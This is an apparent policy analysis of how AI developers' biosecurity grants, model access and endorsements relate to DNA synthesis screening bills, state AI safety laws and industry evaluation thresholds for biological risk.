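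- The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory intends to build GPT-Rosalind into a system for screening altered enzymes.
- The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine development, is getting access for its effort to produce vaccines faster, including against the Ebola outbreak that was under way at the time.

These are serious users with plausible needs, and the descriptions are fairly modest. Livermore's Shankar Sundaram says only that the work "may help" to strengthen the scientific basis for biodefence. However, the terms let OpenAI narrow or withdraw access as circumstances change. This is a sensible precaution with a dangerous tool, but awkward for a laboratory that has come to rely on it.

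The programme could also create a conflict of interest for governments, because a government whose health agencies depend on a model may be slower to restrict it. In the launch announcement, OpenAI offers GPT-Rosalind to American and allied government teams. It also lists the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute, which both test AI models, among the public bodies it works with on biosecurity. But so far, the institutions that OpenAI names as users are not the ones that test its models.

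### The Nuclear Threat Initiative grant

OpenAI's grant to NTI is one of 14 that the company announced on August 17 in *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026), which it also filed under Global Affairs. Nine of the projects concern the economy and five concern society's resilience. Only NTI's is specifically about biological risk. NTI will first test whether organisations in different countries can legally share information about the biological capabilities and risks of AI models and about possible safeguards. It will then design a basic system for sharing it.

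The legal question is an obstacle. Severance told Scientific American that countries' rules differ and that developers and biosecurity experts need to know the limits on what they can discuss. An answer would help developers, because a company that finds a dangerous ability in its model may not know what it can legally tell a foreign laboratory. It would also help everyone else, and no single laboratory has much reason to pay for it, so the grant could fill a gap while also serving the donor.

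The amounts are small, and NTI's share is not public. The API credits may be worth far less than Scientific American reported, because OpenAI's announcement gives $1 million as the maximum for all the projects together, not for each one. If OpenAI's version is right, the credits are worth no more than the cash, even at full price. NTI plans to use its credits to label information so it can analyse more.

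OpenAI presents the grants as a follow-up to its April 2026 policy paper, *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*. At the time it promised to support people in "testing, challenging, and building on" its ideas, and in August it added that independent organisations can challenge assumptions, "including ours". This is more than many corporate donors would put in writing, and a recipient that later criticises OpenAI can quote these statements.

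The chosen projects give a rough idea of how broad the invitation is. The Institute for Security and Technology will work out when companies and governments should respond to an AI system that improves itself without control, an uncomfortable topic for a developer. The Tax Foundation will study how governments should raise revenue as AI changes the economy. Two other projects examine a "Right to AI", an idea with obvious appeal to a company that sells AI. None of the 14 summaries mentions compulsory testing of models or legal liability for developers.

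This does not show that OpenAI avoided those subjects, because the applicants proposed the projects and perhaps few of them wanted to study liability with OpenAI's money. The nearly 400 unsuccessful proposals would show whether the company turned down its sharper critics, but it has not published a list of them. The projects last six months and will report in 2027. If some of the researchers disagree with OpenAI and it funds their work again, its invitation will look much more credible.

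### The UK AI Biosecurity Lab

The largest public commitment by developers to biosecurity is their support for the UK's new AI Biosecurity Lab, which the government announced on October 24, 2026, four days before its Budget. The Cabinet Office has given the lab two initial tasks, neither of which involves testing the donors' models: detecting new threats earlier and speeding up the development of vaccines and treatments.

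The government plans to pay for scrutiny of AI models as well as biological defences. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) includes the laboratory in a £165 million biosecurity initiative, of which the other £65 million will go to disease surveillance and to treatments for priority pathogens. The same package gives an extra £120 million to the AI Security Institute, partly for testing models. That Budget shows no sign that the companies' gift has reduced official interest in testing, if they hoped it would.

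The laboratory will be an independent nonprofit, and the Cabinet Office hopes it will have enough autonomy to move as fast as a private company. A scientific committee drawn from universities, industry and charities will advise it, but the government has not yet named its members. OpenAI built GPT-Rosalind partly for drug discovery, so it has a commercial interest in the laboratory's advice on regulating AI-designed medicines. The committee's membership and conflict-of-interest rules therefore matter more than they would at an ordinary research centre.

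Stan notes that the government did not say how many years its £100 million would cover. The two official announcements also omit the terms of the companies' support, such as when the credits expire, whether they are valued at list price and what the companies may do with the laboratory's data. The form of the support is unclear too, because the Treasury describes the whole £200 million as "AI model credits" while the Cabinet Office also lists computing power and technical help. Anthropic's pledge of "up to" £100 million has no minimum.

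The laboratory's first task, pathogen-agnostic detection, produces huge quantities of genetic data, and much of the software that sorts the data does not use a chatbot. General computing power could run that software, whereas model credits for Claude or GPT-Rosalind could help mainly with interpreting the results and writing code. Neither kind of support pays for collecting the samples or running the sequencing machines.

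The closest published criticism is of an earlier deal. In July 2025 the British government signed a non-binding partnership with OpenAI that covered security research, data centres and the use of AI in public services. Kirkwood (2025), in *UK Deepens Dependence on US Tech with New OpenAI Partnership*, saw it as part of a push to embed dominant American companies in public institutions. Her objection applies at least as well to a laboratory that will start work using credits from two American companies. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, seems to share some of the concern. He praised the laboratory in the Treasury's announcement but added, "We cannot afford to rely entirely on technology built overseas."

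The government could reply that it has brought in several suppliers. Google DeepMind will join research projects and may provide access to its models, and the British company Basecamp Research will contribute its biology models. A laboratory that uses four companies' tools depends less on any one of them, but it will still depend on companies whose products its findings may affect.

### What £100 million of credits is worth

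A credit's price doesn't measure its cost to the donor or its value to the recipient. Anthropic, for instance, called AUD$3 million of Claude credits for four Australian institutions an "investment", as if they were cash. Nvidia's pledge of $250 million to British AI safety research, which Stan compares with the laboratory deal, also consists of computing power.

The donor's cost depends on how many of the credits the recipient uses, what it costs to run the model, and whether the recipient would otherwise have been a paying customer. For credits with a face value of *F*, the cost is

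*F* × *u* × [*c* + *d* × (1 − *c*)]

where *u* is the share of the credits that the recipient uses, *c* is the cost of providing them as a fraction of the list price, and *d* is the share of the used credits that the recipient would have bought anyway. The second term in the brackets is the profit the donor gives up on those lost sales. The value to the recipient is *F* × *u* × *w*, where *w* is the most it would have paid in cash for each pound's worth of credits it uses.

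All the numbers in the table below are invented. They apply the formula to a gift with a face value of £100 million.

| Case | Used (*u*) | Cost of providing (*c*) | Would have bought anyway (*d*) | Worth to laboratory (*w*) | Cost to donor | Value to laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory uses everything | 100% | 20% | 0% | 80% | £20m | £80m |
| Half the credits expire | 50% | 20% | 0% | 80% | £10m | £40m |
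| Laboratory would have bought half | 100% | 20% | 50% | 80% | £60m | £80m |
| Donor is short of computing power | 100% | 90% | 0% | 60% | £90m | £60m |
| Access is not for sale | 100% | 20% | 0% | 150% | £20m | £150m |

In the first case, the donor spends £20 million and the laboratory gets help worth £80 million, which is an excellent bargain. But the gift is a weak signal, because it costs the donor only a fifth of the sum in the press release. Critics who complain that credits are cheap for the donor therefore have a fair point about how much praise the donor deserves, but not about whether the gift is useful.

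The argument can fail in the fourth case, where a developer has more customers than its chips can serve. Giving computing power to a laboratory then means turning away sales, and once those lost sales are counted, the gift could cost the donor more than it is worth to the laboratory. The fifth case is a restricted model such as GPT-Rosalind. If the laboratory could not get access in any other way, the laboratory's scientists might be willing to pay more than the list price.

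The table leaves out sales made after the credits run out. A laboratory that has built its software around one company's model may buy more credits. If those later sales brought the donor a profit of £15 million in the first case, its net cost would fall from £20 million to £5 million. Credits from competing companies reduce this effect, because the laboratory can compare their models and move its work.

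Outsiders cannot work out the real figures for the British laboratory because the companies have not published what it costs them to run their models for it. The laboratory could provide part of the answer by reporting each year how many credits it used and what it would have bought with the same amount of cash.

### The reasons Anthropic and Google DeepMind give

Anthropic does not appear to have published its reasons for joining the British laboratory, but it has explained its general worry about biology. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reports that, according to the company, evaluations in 2025 found its older models could not meaningfully help with dangerous biological research. Its newer models are better at complex science, so it tightened its safeguards and restricted many questions whose answers have both peaceful and harmful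 uses. In one case the company was concerned partly because it believed the research was meant for a military institute, though it did not know whether anyone planned to make a weapon.

That worry would be a good reason to support a biosecurity laboratory. Anthropic also has a broader relationship with the British government to maintain. Under the *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities*, the two sides intend to explore working together on scientific research, the supply chain for advanced AI and the use of Anthropic's systems by British startups.

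The relationship had recently become strained. In September 2026, about six weeks before the laboratory announcement, Anthropic declined to let the UK AI Security Institute test its Claude Mythos 5.1 model before release. The decision caused concern in the government and at the institute, according to people familiar with it cited in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026). Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) describes fears in Britain that only Washington would review frontier models. Anthropic did promise "wide-ranging access" to another institute, which had reviewed cybersecurity incidents at OpenAI.

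No public evidence links the two events or shows that the later pledge was a peace offering. A three-way deal with the government and OpenAI may well have been under discussion before September. Testing before release puts a product at risk in a way that credits for vaccine research do not, so by the reasoning about costly signals, a regulator should learn more about Anthropic from its decision on testing.

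Google DeepMind set out its reasons more fully. On July 16, 2026, it launched a "bioresilience" programme with Isomorphic Labs, a sister company that uses AI to design drugs. Isomorphic Labs' *Our approach to bioresilience* (2026) attributes the growing danger to changing natural ecosystems, global travel and the possible misuse of AI, and presents AI as an essential part of the response. According to The Next Web's *Google DeepMind launched an AI biosecurity programme to fight biological threats*, the programme aims to stop people misusing DeepMind's models and to help governments and scientists use AI against outbreaks.

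This is close to OpenAI's account, in which AI is one danger among several and also the best available defence. The argument may be correct, and many biologists with no stake in these companies want better tools. But accepting it would mean using more of the products the companies sell. Isomorphic in particular would benefit if governments decided that faster drug design was the answer to pandemics. A developer that wanted only to reduce the risk from its own models could also decline to train them on the most dangerous biological data, without needing a partnership or selling anything.

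Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026) points out that the launch came days after DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said that governments should set up a standards body for frontier AI. The timing may help explain why DeepMind publicised its biosecurity partnerships in July, since the company could have wanted to appear responsible while proposing how governments should oversee it. But the timing explains very little about why DeepMind began the work, because it had built more than 15 of these partnerships over the previous year.

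## Legal texts: who defines the biological risk

In its biodefence plan of June 4, 2026, OpenAI asked governments for no new laws. On the same day, a think tank published a letter in which OpenAI's chief executive and his main competitors asked Congress for a law making synthesis screening compulsory. If developers' money shapes how regulators define biological risk, as critics claim, the effects should appear in laws and bills. These are easier to study than motives because their wording, dates and sponsors are public.

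### The letter to Congress

The Foundation for American Innovation's signed statement *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) asks legislators to impose two checks on sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA and on makers of the machines that produce them. Sellers would have to screen each order for dangerous sequences and confirm that the customer is legitimate. They would also keep records, so that investigators could trace a threat to its source even if each piece had looked harmless when ordered.

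The signatories mention AI mainly to explain the urgency. They write that AI systems now outperform virologists on questions about laboratory procedures, though they call the evidence on present-day threats "genuinely mixed". They add that support for screening "does not depend on any particular view of AI", and they ask nothing of AI developers.

The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed, along with Microsoft AI head Mustafa Suleyman and Meta's chief AI officer. Two of the OpenAI Foundation's grant-makers, Wojciech Zaremba and Jacob Trefethen, also signed. The congressional biotechnology commission counted 69 signatories in its June newsletter (NSCEB, 2026), and others joined later.

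The signatories include the heads of SecureBio and NTI and founders of Red Queen Bio, Valthos and Fourth Eon Biosecurity. OpenAI or its Foundation has supported all five organisations with grants, investment or model access, although NTI's grant came two months after the letter. These signatories would probably have signed anyway, since preventing biological attacks is their job. The list also includes people who disagree with the developers on many issues, such as Sayash Kapoor, a co-author of *AI Snake Oil*, and Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology.

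The organisers were two think tanks, the conservative-leaning Foundation for American Innovation and the Institute for Progress. Josh Wentzel, one of the organisers, explained the purpose to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry*. He hoped that agreement between AI companies and DNA sellers would persuade Congress to pass a particular bill, which he called "bipartisan, concrete, achievable, and noncontroversial".

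### What the bill would require, and of whom

Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, had introduced that bill, the U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), on January 29. It would give the Commerce Department a year to write binding rules for "covered providers", meaning anyone who sells synthetic DNA or RNA, or the equipment for making it, to people in the United States. Under those rules:

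- Sellers would screen orders against an official list of sequences of concern and verify their customers.
- They would be able to submit information about suspicious orders to a shared system, which would look for people splitting a dangerous sequence between several companies.
- Auditors would check sellers' work, partly by placing test orders or otherwise trying to get past the screening at random intervals.
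- Anyone receiving federal funds could buy only from sellers that comply.

The government could sue a company that broke the screening rules for up to $750,000, and an individual for up to $500,000. The bill also makes concessions to industry, including faster review for universities with good records and exemptions from customer checks for clearly harmless products.

A company that only builds AI models is not a covered provider under the bill, so OpenAI could support all of it without changing ChatGPT. The words "artificial intelligence" do not appear in the text. Its closest references to AI are a remark that people can increasingly design new sequences and an instruction to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to research models that predict what a sequence does.

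Congress had not passed the bill as of November 12, 2026, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's (NTI) *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* A House bill on the same subject was not introduced until August 31, when it was referred to the Energy and Commerce Committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197* (2026). Both bills will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless it passes them first. NTI wants the sponsors to combine the bills, cover every supplier whether or not its customers have federal money, and have NIST test screening systems against AI-designed sequences.

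A weaker bill, the *Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* (2025), passed the House on July 21, according to BillTrack50. The House Science Committee's summary, *H.R. 3029, the Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act*, says the bill would strengthen biosecurity "without regulation" by supporting voluntary standards. By November, neither chamber had passed the bill preferred by four of the most powerful people in AI.

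In the meantime, the White House acted on its own, issuing a policy on November 5 that requires anyone with federal life sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code), verify customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027. It doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, and a later president could change it.

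American government guidance had recommended since 2010, before OpenAI existed, that DNA sellers keep records for eight years. This limits how much credit the letter can get for the eight-year rule, even though the signatories asked for record-keeping, the Senate bill as introduced did not explicitly require it, and a federal policy requiring it appeared five months later.

### Does screening take the pressure off models?

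The bill fits the first claim's prediction because it puts the burden outside the model. A critic could say developers are steering Congress toward regulating another industry. Amba Kak, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, a research group that favours stronger AI regulation, makes a more general argument in the institute's *AI giants go on charm offensive to avert public backlash*. She thinks public fear of AI has made it impossible for the companies to oppose every rule, so they try to put themselves "in the driver's seat". Her colleague Sarah Myers West argues in the institute's *What normal Americans not AI companies want for AI* that companies support certain measures to prevent bolder reform.

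Neither was talking about DNA screening. Quartz reports different objections from opponents of mandatory screening, who complain that deciding which sequences are dangerous is subjective and that the costs could burden small companies. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) lists regulatory capture among the challenges for screening policy, along with gridlock in Congress and the limits of American jurisdiction.

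The history of DNA synthesis screening is good evidence against the suspicion that AI developers invented it as a distraction. DNA sellers formed a consortium to develop voluntary screening in 2009. NTI and the World Economic Forum called for a common global system in January 2020. In January 2024, two prominent scientists, David Baker and George Church, asked for tighter rules (Institute for Protein Design, *David Baker and George Church call for enhanced controls on DNA synthesis*, 2024). An earlier bill, the Securing Gene Synthesis Act, would also have made screening compulsory (American Enterprise Institute, *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*).

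Other people started the campaign for the Senate bill, and AI developers joined it. Evans, Lim and Jeffery (2026) write in *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026 is a Major Step* that a recommendation from the congressional biotechnology commission partly inspired the bill. The commission published its report in April 2025. A press release from Senator Tom Cotton's office listed the commission, the DNA sellers Twist and IDT, and several others as supporters, but no AI developer. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2026) praised the bill on February 5. OpenAI's endorsement appears in the commission's June newsletter, as a LinkedIn post.

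The companies facing the new duty want it, which is also some evidence that AI developers aren't shifting an unfair burden onto DNA sellers. Twist's chief executive signed the letter, along with leaders of Ansa Biotechnologies and ATUM, which also make DNA. But the sellers have commercial reasons to support the law. Those that already screen would no longer compete against companies that save money by not screening. Aclid, which endorsed the bill and whose chief executive signed the letter, sells screening software. It is a much better example of Yandle's bootlegger than OpenAI, because the law would bring it customers.

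Hovde, Weathers and Franz (2026), in *Competitive Compliance*, dispute the charge that large DNA sellers want the law in order to crush small ones. They point out that free screening tools exist, that many companies already screen because they sell to federally funded laboratories, and that small firms tend to make specialised products for which screening is a minor cost. They also cite an estimate that 20% of orders go unscreened, and a British analysis that found £3.50 of security benefits for every £1 spent on compulsory screening. Two of the three work for an advocacy group that supports the policy, and all three accept that skilled review of flagged orders can be expensive. Their argument about small DNA firms still seems sound, but it doesn't address whether the law helps AI developers, who don't sell DNA.

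Another reply is that DNA sales would need safeguards even if models were strictly regulated. Transformer's *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination* predicts that some developers will release language models with no safeguards, and notes that only 3% of specialised biological design tools had safety measures in 2025. A rule for OpenAI would not affect a free tool that someone had already downloaded, but a DNA seller could still refuse that person's order. I find this the most persuasive reason to pass the bill, whatever the developers' motives.

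People can support one rule without opposing another. NTI's president, Wormuth, who signed the letter, describes screening as critical but "not the only guardrail we should rely on". The Institute for Progress' *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* calls mandatory screening the most important step, but one part of a broader set of defences. Amodei asked for compulsory testing of capable models the month after he signed. Fortune (2026) reported in July that AI labs wanted government-backed guidance that could verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules.

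These replies make it very unlikely that screening is a trick, but they don't explain why developers put their names to this proposal. It is still plausible that they did so partly because they gave up little by signing. Their record on laws that apply to their own models is better evidence of their motives.

### How state laws describe the danger

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, was the first American statute aimed at catastrophic risks from frontier models. It requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework and follow it. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a ban on releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December after securing amendments that dropped the ban and brought it close to California's law.

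Leading developers had already defined biological danger in voluntary safety frameworks. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December. President Biden issued his executive order on AI between those two dates. All three texts group biological weapons with chemical, radiological and nuclear ones, a category officials abbreviate as CBRN.

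| Text | Scale of harm | How it describes the danger | Consequence for the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy, September 2023 | Thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | The model substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines or textbooks | Stronger safeguards, by its own promise |
| Executive order, October 2023 | No figure | The model substantially lowers the barrier for non-experts to make or use a CBRN weapon | Report safety tests to the government |
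| OpenAI's framework, December 2023 | Many deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | The model lets someone with basic training create a CBRN threat | No release without safeguards, by its own promise |
| RAISE Act as first passed, June 2025 | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | The model materially enables the creation or use of a CBRN weapon | Written safety plan, and no release if the risk is unreasonable |
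| SB 53, September 2025 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | The model gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon | Publish a safety framework and follow it |

The state laws and company policies are clearly similar, and the main biological worry in both is uplift. The companies wrote some of this down before the states did, so legislators may have borrowed from them. But officials had grouped these weapons together for decades, and many of the same experts advised both companies and governments, so similar wording doesn't show who copied whom. The states also chose much lower thresholds. An attack that killed 60 people would count under SB 53 but fall far short of the thousands of deaths in Anthropic's original policy.

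The developers' influence is clearer in how SB 53 works than in how it defines harm. California decided which catastrophes matter, but it left each developer to describe the thresholds it uses to judge whether a model could cause one. If a developer decides that a model becomes dangerous only when it can guide a complete novice through every step of making a weapon, the state can punish the developer for breaking its own framework, but the law contains no stricter threshold for the state to impose. When Anthropic endorsed the bill, it pointed out that the requirements would formalise what leading developers already did, so a voluntary practice became a legal duty without anyone needing to make a grant.

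Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on September 8, 2025, three weeks before Governor Gavin Newsom signed it, when an endorsement could still help the bill. OpenAI did not endorse it. In August, the company asked Newsom to treat developers as complying with state rules if they met federal or European ones, such as the European Union's Code of Practice. Several industry groups opposed the bill outright.

New York is a messier case. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, criticised the RAISE Act in June 2025 as too broad and potentially hard on smaller companies. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the softened version after Hochul signed it. Meanwhile, Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was campaigning against Alex Bores, the legislator who sponsored the act. Brockman gave the money personally, so the campaign shouldn't be treated as company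 policy. But it shows why a letter about DNA is weak evidence of how a developer's leaders feel about regulating models.

Congress has also considered rules for AI models. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would require developers of the most advanced systems to take part in a federal testing programme before release. If a developer campaigned for such a bill, that would be far better evidence of its motives than support for DNA screening.

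### The Illinois liability bill

The same kind of definition can also protect developers. In April 2026, Wired reported that OpenAI supported an Illinois bill, SB 3444, which would limit developers' liability for "critical harms". These included killing or seriously injuring at least 100 people, or causing at least $1 billion in property damage, for example with a biological weapon created using a model. A developer would not be liable if it had published the required safety and transparency reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI argued that the approach would reduce serious risks while keeping the technology widely available. Anthropic opposed the bill.

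California's law requires developers to do more because of catastrophic biological risk, whereas the Illinois bill, as Wired described it, would reduce what victims could recover after a biological catastrophe. A merely careless developer would be better protected if its model helped to kill 100 people than if it helped to kill 20, because the bill's liability shield would cover only the larger attack. Some limit on liability is defensible, since a single enormous claim could bankrupt a company that had taken reasonable care. But governments usually address that risk by requiring insurance or capping damages, which leaves victims with some compensation.

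OpenAI's position in Illinois is better evidence for the critics than anything in the screening letter, because the company stood to gain directly. Anthropic, however, backed SB 53 when OpenAI would not, and then opposed the shield OpenAI wanted in Illinois. Both companies fund biosecurity, so that funding doesn't reliably predict how a developer will respond to a bill about models.

### RAND and the 2023 executive order

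The best-documented case of philanthropic money linked to an official definition of AI's biological risk involves Open Philanthropy, not an AI developer. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. In 2023 it gave RAND, a large American think tank, more than $15 million for work on AI and biosecurity. Politico reported that December that RAND researchers had helped draft Biden's executive order on AI.

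The order called for developers to report their safety tests on models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10²³. The order also directed agencies that fund biological research to make their grantees buy DNA from suppliers that screen orders. Critics at the time thought the funder's worries about catastrophe had crowded out more immediate problems.

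Open Philanthropy was not neutral, since Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic and the organisation had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017. But it did not build models, and an order that made developers report to the government does not look like an attempt to favour them. Its staff most likely feared AI-assisted pandemics and funded experts who shared that fear. When officials needed help quickly, those experts were available. A developer could gain influence in the same way by funding experts whose views already suited its interests.

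Politico's report doesn't show that the order would have been much different without the grants. RAND had advised the government on national security for decades, and its chief executive, Jason Matheny, had recently worked in the White House, so officials might well have consulted it anyway.

A legal definition of biological risk may not last. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which ended the duty to report on models. DNA screening remained a policy, and the rules issued in November 2026 are stricter than the ones they replaced. This difference suits developers, but screening may also have lasted because it had support from both parties and from the industry it would regulate.

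### Is bioweapons uplift the wrong thing to worry about?

In *Mind the Gap* (2024), Heidy Khlaaf, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker argue that attention to hypothetical CBRN weapons has narrowed the debate and drawn it away from existing military uses of AI, such as surveillance and choosing targets. Commercial models can contain personal data that helps armed forces identify people, and errors by these models can kill civilians. On this view, a model that passes every bioweapons test could still be dangerous if its developer sells it to an army.

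Their criticism of the screening bill applies equally to SB 53, which also defines danger largely through rare catastrophes. It is persuasive about what such definitions omit. A regulator who spends all year on bioweapons evaluations has less time for military targeting, and developers would probably rather discuss hypothetical weapons than their own military contracts. But an omission from one law doesn't prevent a legislature from passing another, and a small chance of a pandemic that kills millions deserves some attention even while people are dying from other causes. Showing that biosecurity funding caused the neglect would require evidence that officials had considered rules on military AI and dropped them to work on biology.

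In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a wave of state laws that he said was hurting start-ups. Amodei replied that Anthropic preferred a national standard, that start-ups were among its most important customers, and that SB 53 exempted companies with revenue below $500 million.

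The exemption is a good answer to the concern about start-ups but a weaker one to the charge of regulatory capture in general, because a law can help Anthropic against large rivals without affecting small ones. However, SB 53 mainly required developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, which is not expensive for a company like Google and would be hard to use against it. Sacks's complaint was also about essays, speeches and endorsements, not biosecurity grants.

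### Can anyone trace a text to a grant?

Most of the influence visible in these episodes came through channels other than biosecurity grants. OpenAI's request to Newsom was lobbying. Political spending also matters, and it can exceed spending on biosecurity. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. That is more than the OpenAI Foundation's $17.2 million grant to SecureBio. The screening letter was a public statement that probably drew attention because of who had signed it. SB 53 codified practices that developers had already adopted. All of these methods would still be available without any biosecurity grants.

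A grantee's agreement with a legal text does not show that the grant influenced it. The grant would have to have paid for a specific proposal that came before the text, and there should be some sign that the drafters used the proposal, such as distinctive wording or an acknowledgement. It would also help to know that nobody else had already suggested the same thing.

The bill's requirement for surprise tests of DNA sellers shows how hard this last condition is to meet. Members of Congress also recommended having outsiders try to order dangerous sequences, in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Julia Brownley (2024), and credited Biden's executive order with recognising the need for such tests. RAND researchers helped with the order, and Open Philanthropy paid for some of RAND's work, so a philanthropist's money can be loosely linked to a clause in a Senate bill. But nobody has shown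 that RAND wrote that part of the order, and testing a security system by trying to get past it is a common idea.

No public evidence connects a grant from an AI developer or the OpenAI Foundation to the wording of the screening bill, SB 53, the RAISE Act or the Illinois bill. In several cases the dates make a connection unlikely. NTI's award from OpenAI is for a different project, and NTI had been asking for universal DNA screening for years before it got the money. If Congress adopts NTI's suggestions in 2027, it would be misleading to say that OpenAI bought the law.

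The absence of a trace is only moderately reassuring, because staff who draft bills rarely list everyone they spoke to, and a grant could have a subtler effect by affecting which experts have time to brief them. The large developer-linked biosecurity grants are also very recent, while most of these texts took shape in 2025 or earlier, so later rules will be a better test. Under the Senate bill, the Commerce Department would consult industry experts and academics about which sequences belong on the official list, and some of the obvious people to ask now work for organisations that OpenAI or its Foundation supports. If the department published these experts' advice alongside their funding sources, outsiders could at least check whether the grantees' advice differed from everyone else's.

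## Testing practice: who sets the evaluation norms

California's SB 53 requires developers to follow safety frameworks they write themselves, so their tests can gain legal force without any official having designed them. The second claim about developers' spending is that it sets evaluation norms in a similar way. A developer decides how dangerous a model can become before it needs stronger safeguards, builds or pays for a test of that danger, and publishes the result when it releases the model. Other developers adopt similar tests, and eventually a standard or law refers to accepted practice, which by then is mostly what developers already do.

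### From company thresholds to the EU's Code of Practice

Developers published the first thresholds in 2023. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, says in its *Careers* that it helped propose this kind of safety policy. By May 2025 six developers had a threshold for biology. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body they fund, compared the six in *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) and found an "emerging industry consensus". Under that consensus, a model crosses the threshold if it significantly helps people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat, compared with the other resources available to them.

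Nobody has defined "significantly", and the Forum acknowledges that developers have to use their own judgement. Developers also use different baselines. OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021, Anthropic with the online resources of 2023, and Amazon with whatever research and tools are publicly available. In an invented example, novices succeed at a laboratory task 2% of the time with the tools of 2021, 5% with everything freely available today, and 6% with a new model. The model triples their success rate by OpenAI's standard but raises it by only a fifth by Amazon's. Both figures would be accurate, so the choice of baseline could affect whether a developer sees a reason to delay a release.

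The consensus covers only novices, though some of the six companies also have thresholds for help given to trained biologists. NTI's Hayley Severance, who worries more about skilled groups, might well have started with them instead. A regulator who adopts the industry's threshold therefore also adopts its view of which attackers matter most.

Developers also wrote many of the early tests. In December 2024 the Frontier Model Forum published a list of 18 biological evaluations from the previous two years. Nine came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic, two from government institutes, and seven from other groups, including SecureBio and RAND. The list is incomplete, and each entry counts equally, whether it is a few lines in a company's model report or a full research paper. Still, the list suggests that developers did a large share of the early work, but not all of it.

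SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, published in April 2025, is probably the best-known test from outside the companies. Virology experts wrote and reviewed its 279 questions, which cover laboratory methods and what to do when an experiment goes wrong, but leave out explicitly hazardous material. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) uses the 107 questions that do not require an image and reports that experts scored only 21.1% on them. It places Beam among the highest-scoring systems but cautions that the test measures knowledge, not the ability to carry out an attack.

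SecureBio gets money from developers, but that does not show they paid for this test. If they hoped for a reassuring result, they did not get one. The June 2026 letter to Congress cited this kind of result to explain why its request was urgent. Alarming results can suit developers too, but it is hard to believe OpenAI would have chosen to have its products compared with virologists in this way.

Developers have had a lot of freedom in the next step, reporting. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) point out that model reports often leave out basic details of how the developer ran its tests. OpenAI, for example, changed a published benchmark from multiple choice to open-ended questions when it tested its o3 model. This made the benchmark harder, and so arguably better, but readers can only follow such a change if the company documents it.

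STREAM is a checklist for reports on chemical and biological tests of AI models. A developer following it would state which results would show that a model has or lacks a worrying ability. The developer would also disclose which version of the model it tested, which safeguards were switched on, how long staff had to interpret the results before release, and any notable disagreement about what the results meant. Developers might find several of these disclosures embarrassing.

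None of STREAM's eight authors worked for a developer. Two came from SecureBio, two from METR and two from GovAI, a research group on AI governance, while the other two were a Stanford researcher and an independent researcher. But the 23 experts they consulted included people from AI companies, and the paper cites the Frontier Model Forum's brief as evidence of more agreement about thresholds in this area than in most others. So the industry's account of its own consensus entered an independent standard within three months. STREAM also covers only the quality of reporting, so a developer could satisfy it by clearly reporting a weak test.

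Company practice comes closest to law in the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, finished in July 2025. Developers can choose to follow the code to comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission appointed the chairs who led the drafting. They describe themselves as independent experts with experience in industry, academia and policymaking, in a statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks. Hill (2025) reports in *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that the process had nearly 1,000 participants and that the Commission would be able to enforce the rules for new models from August 2026 and for existing ones a year later.

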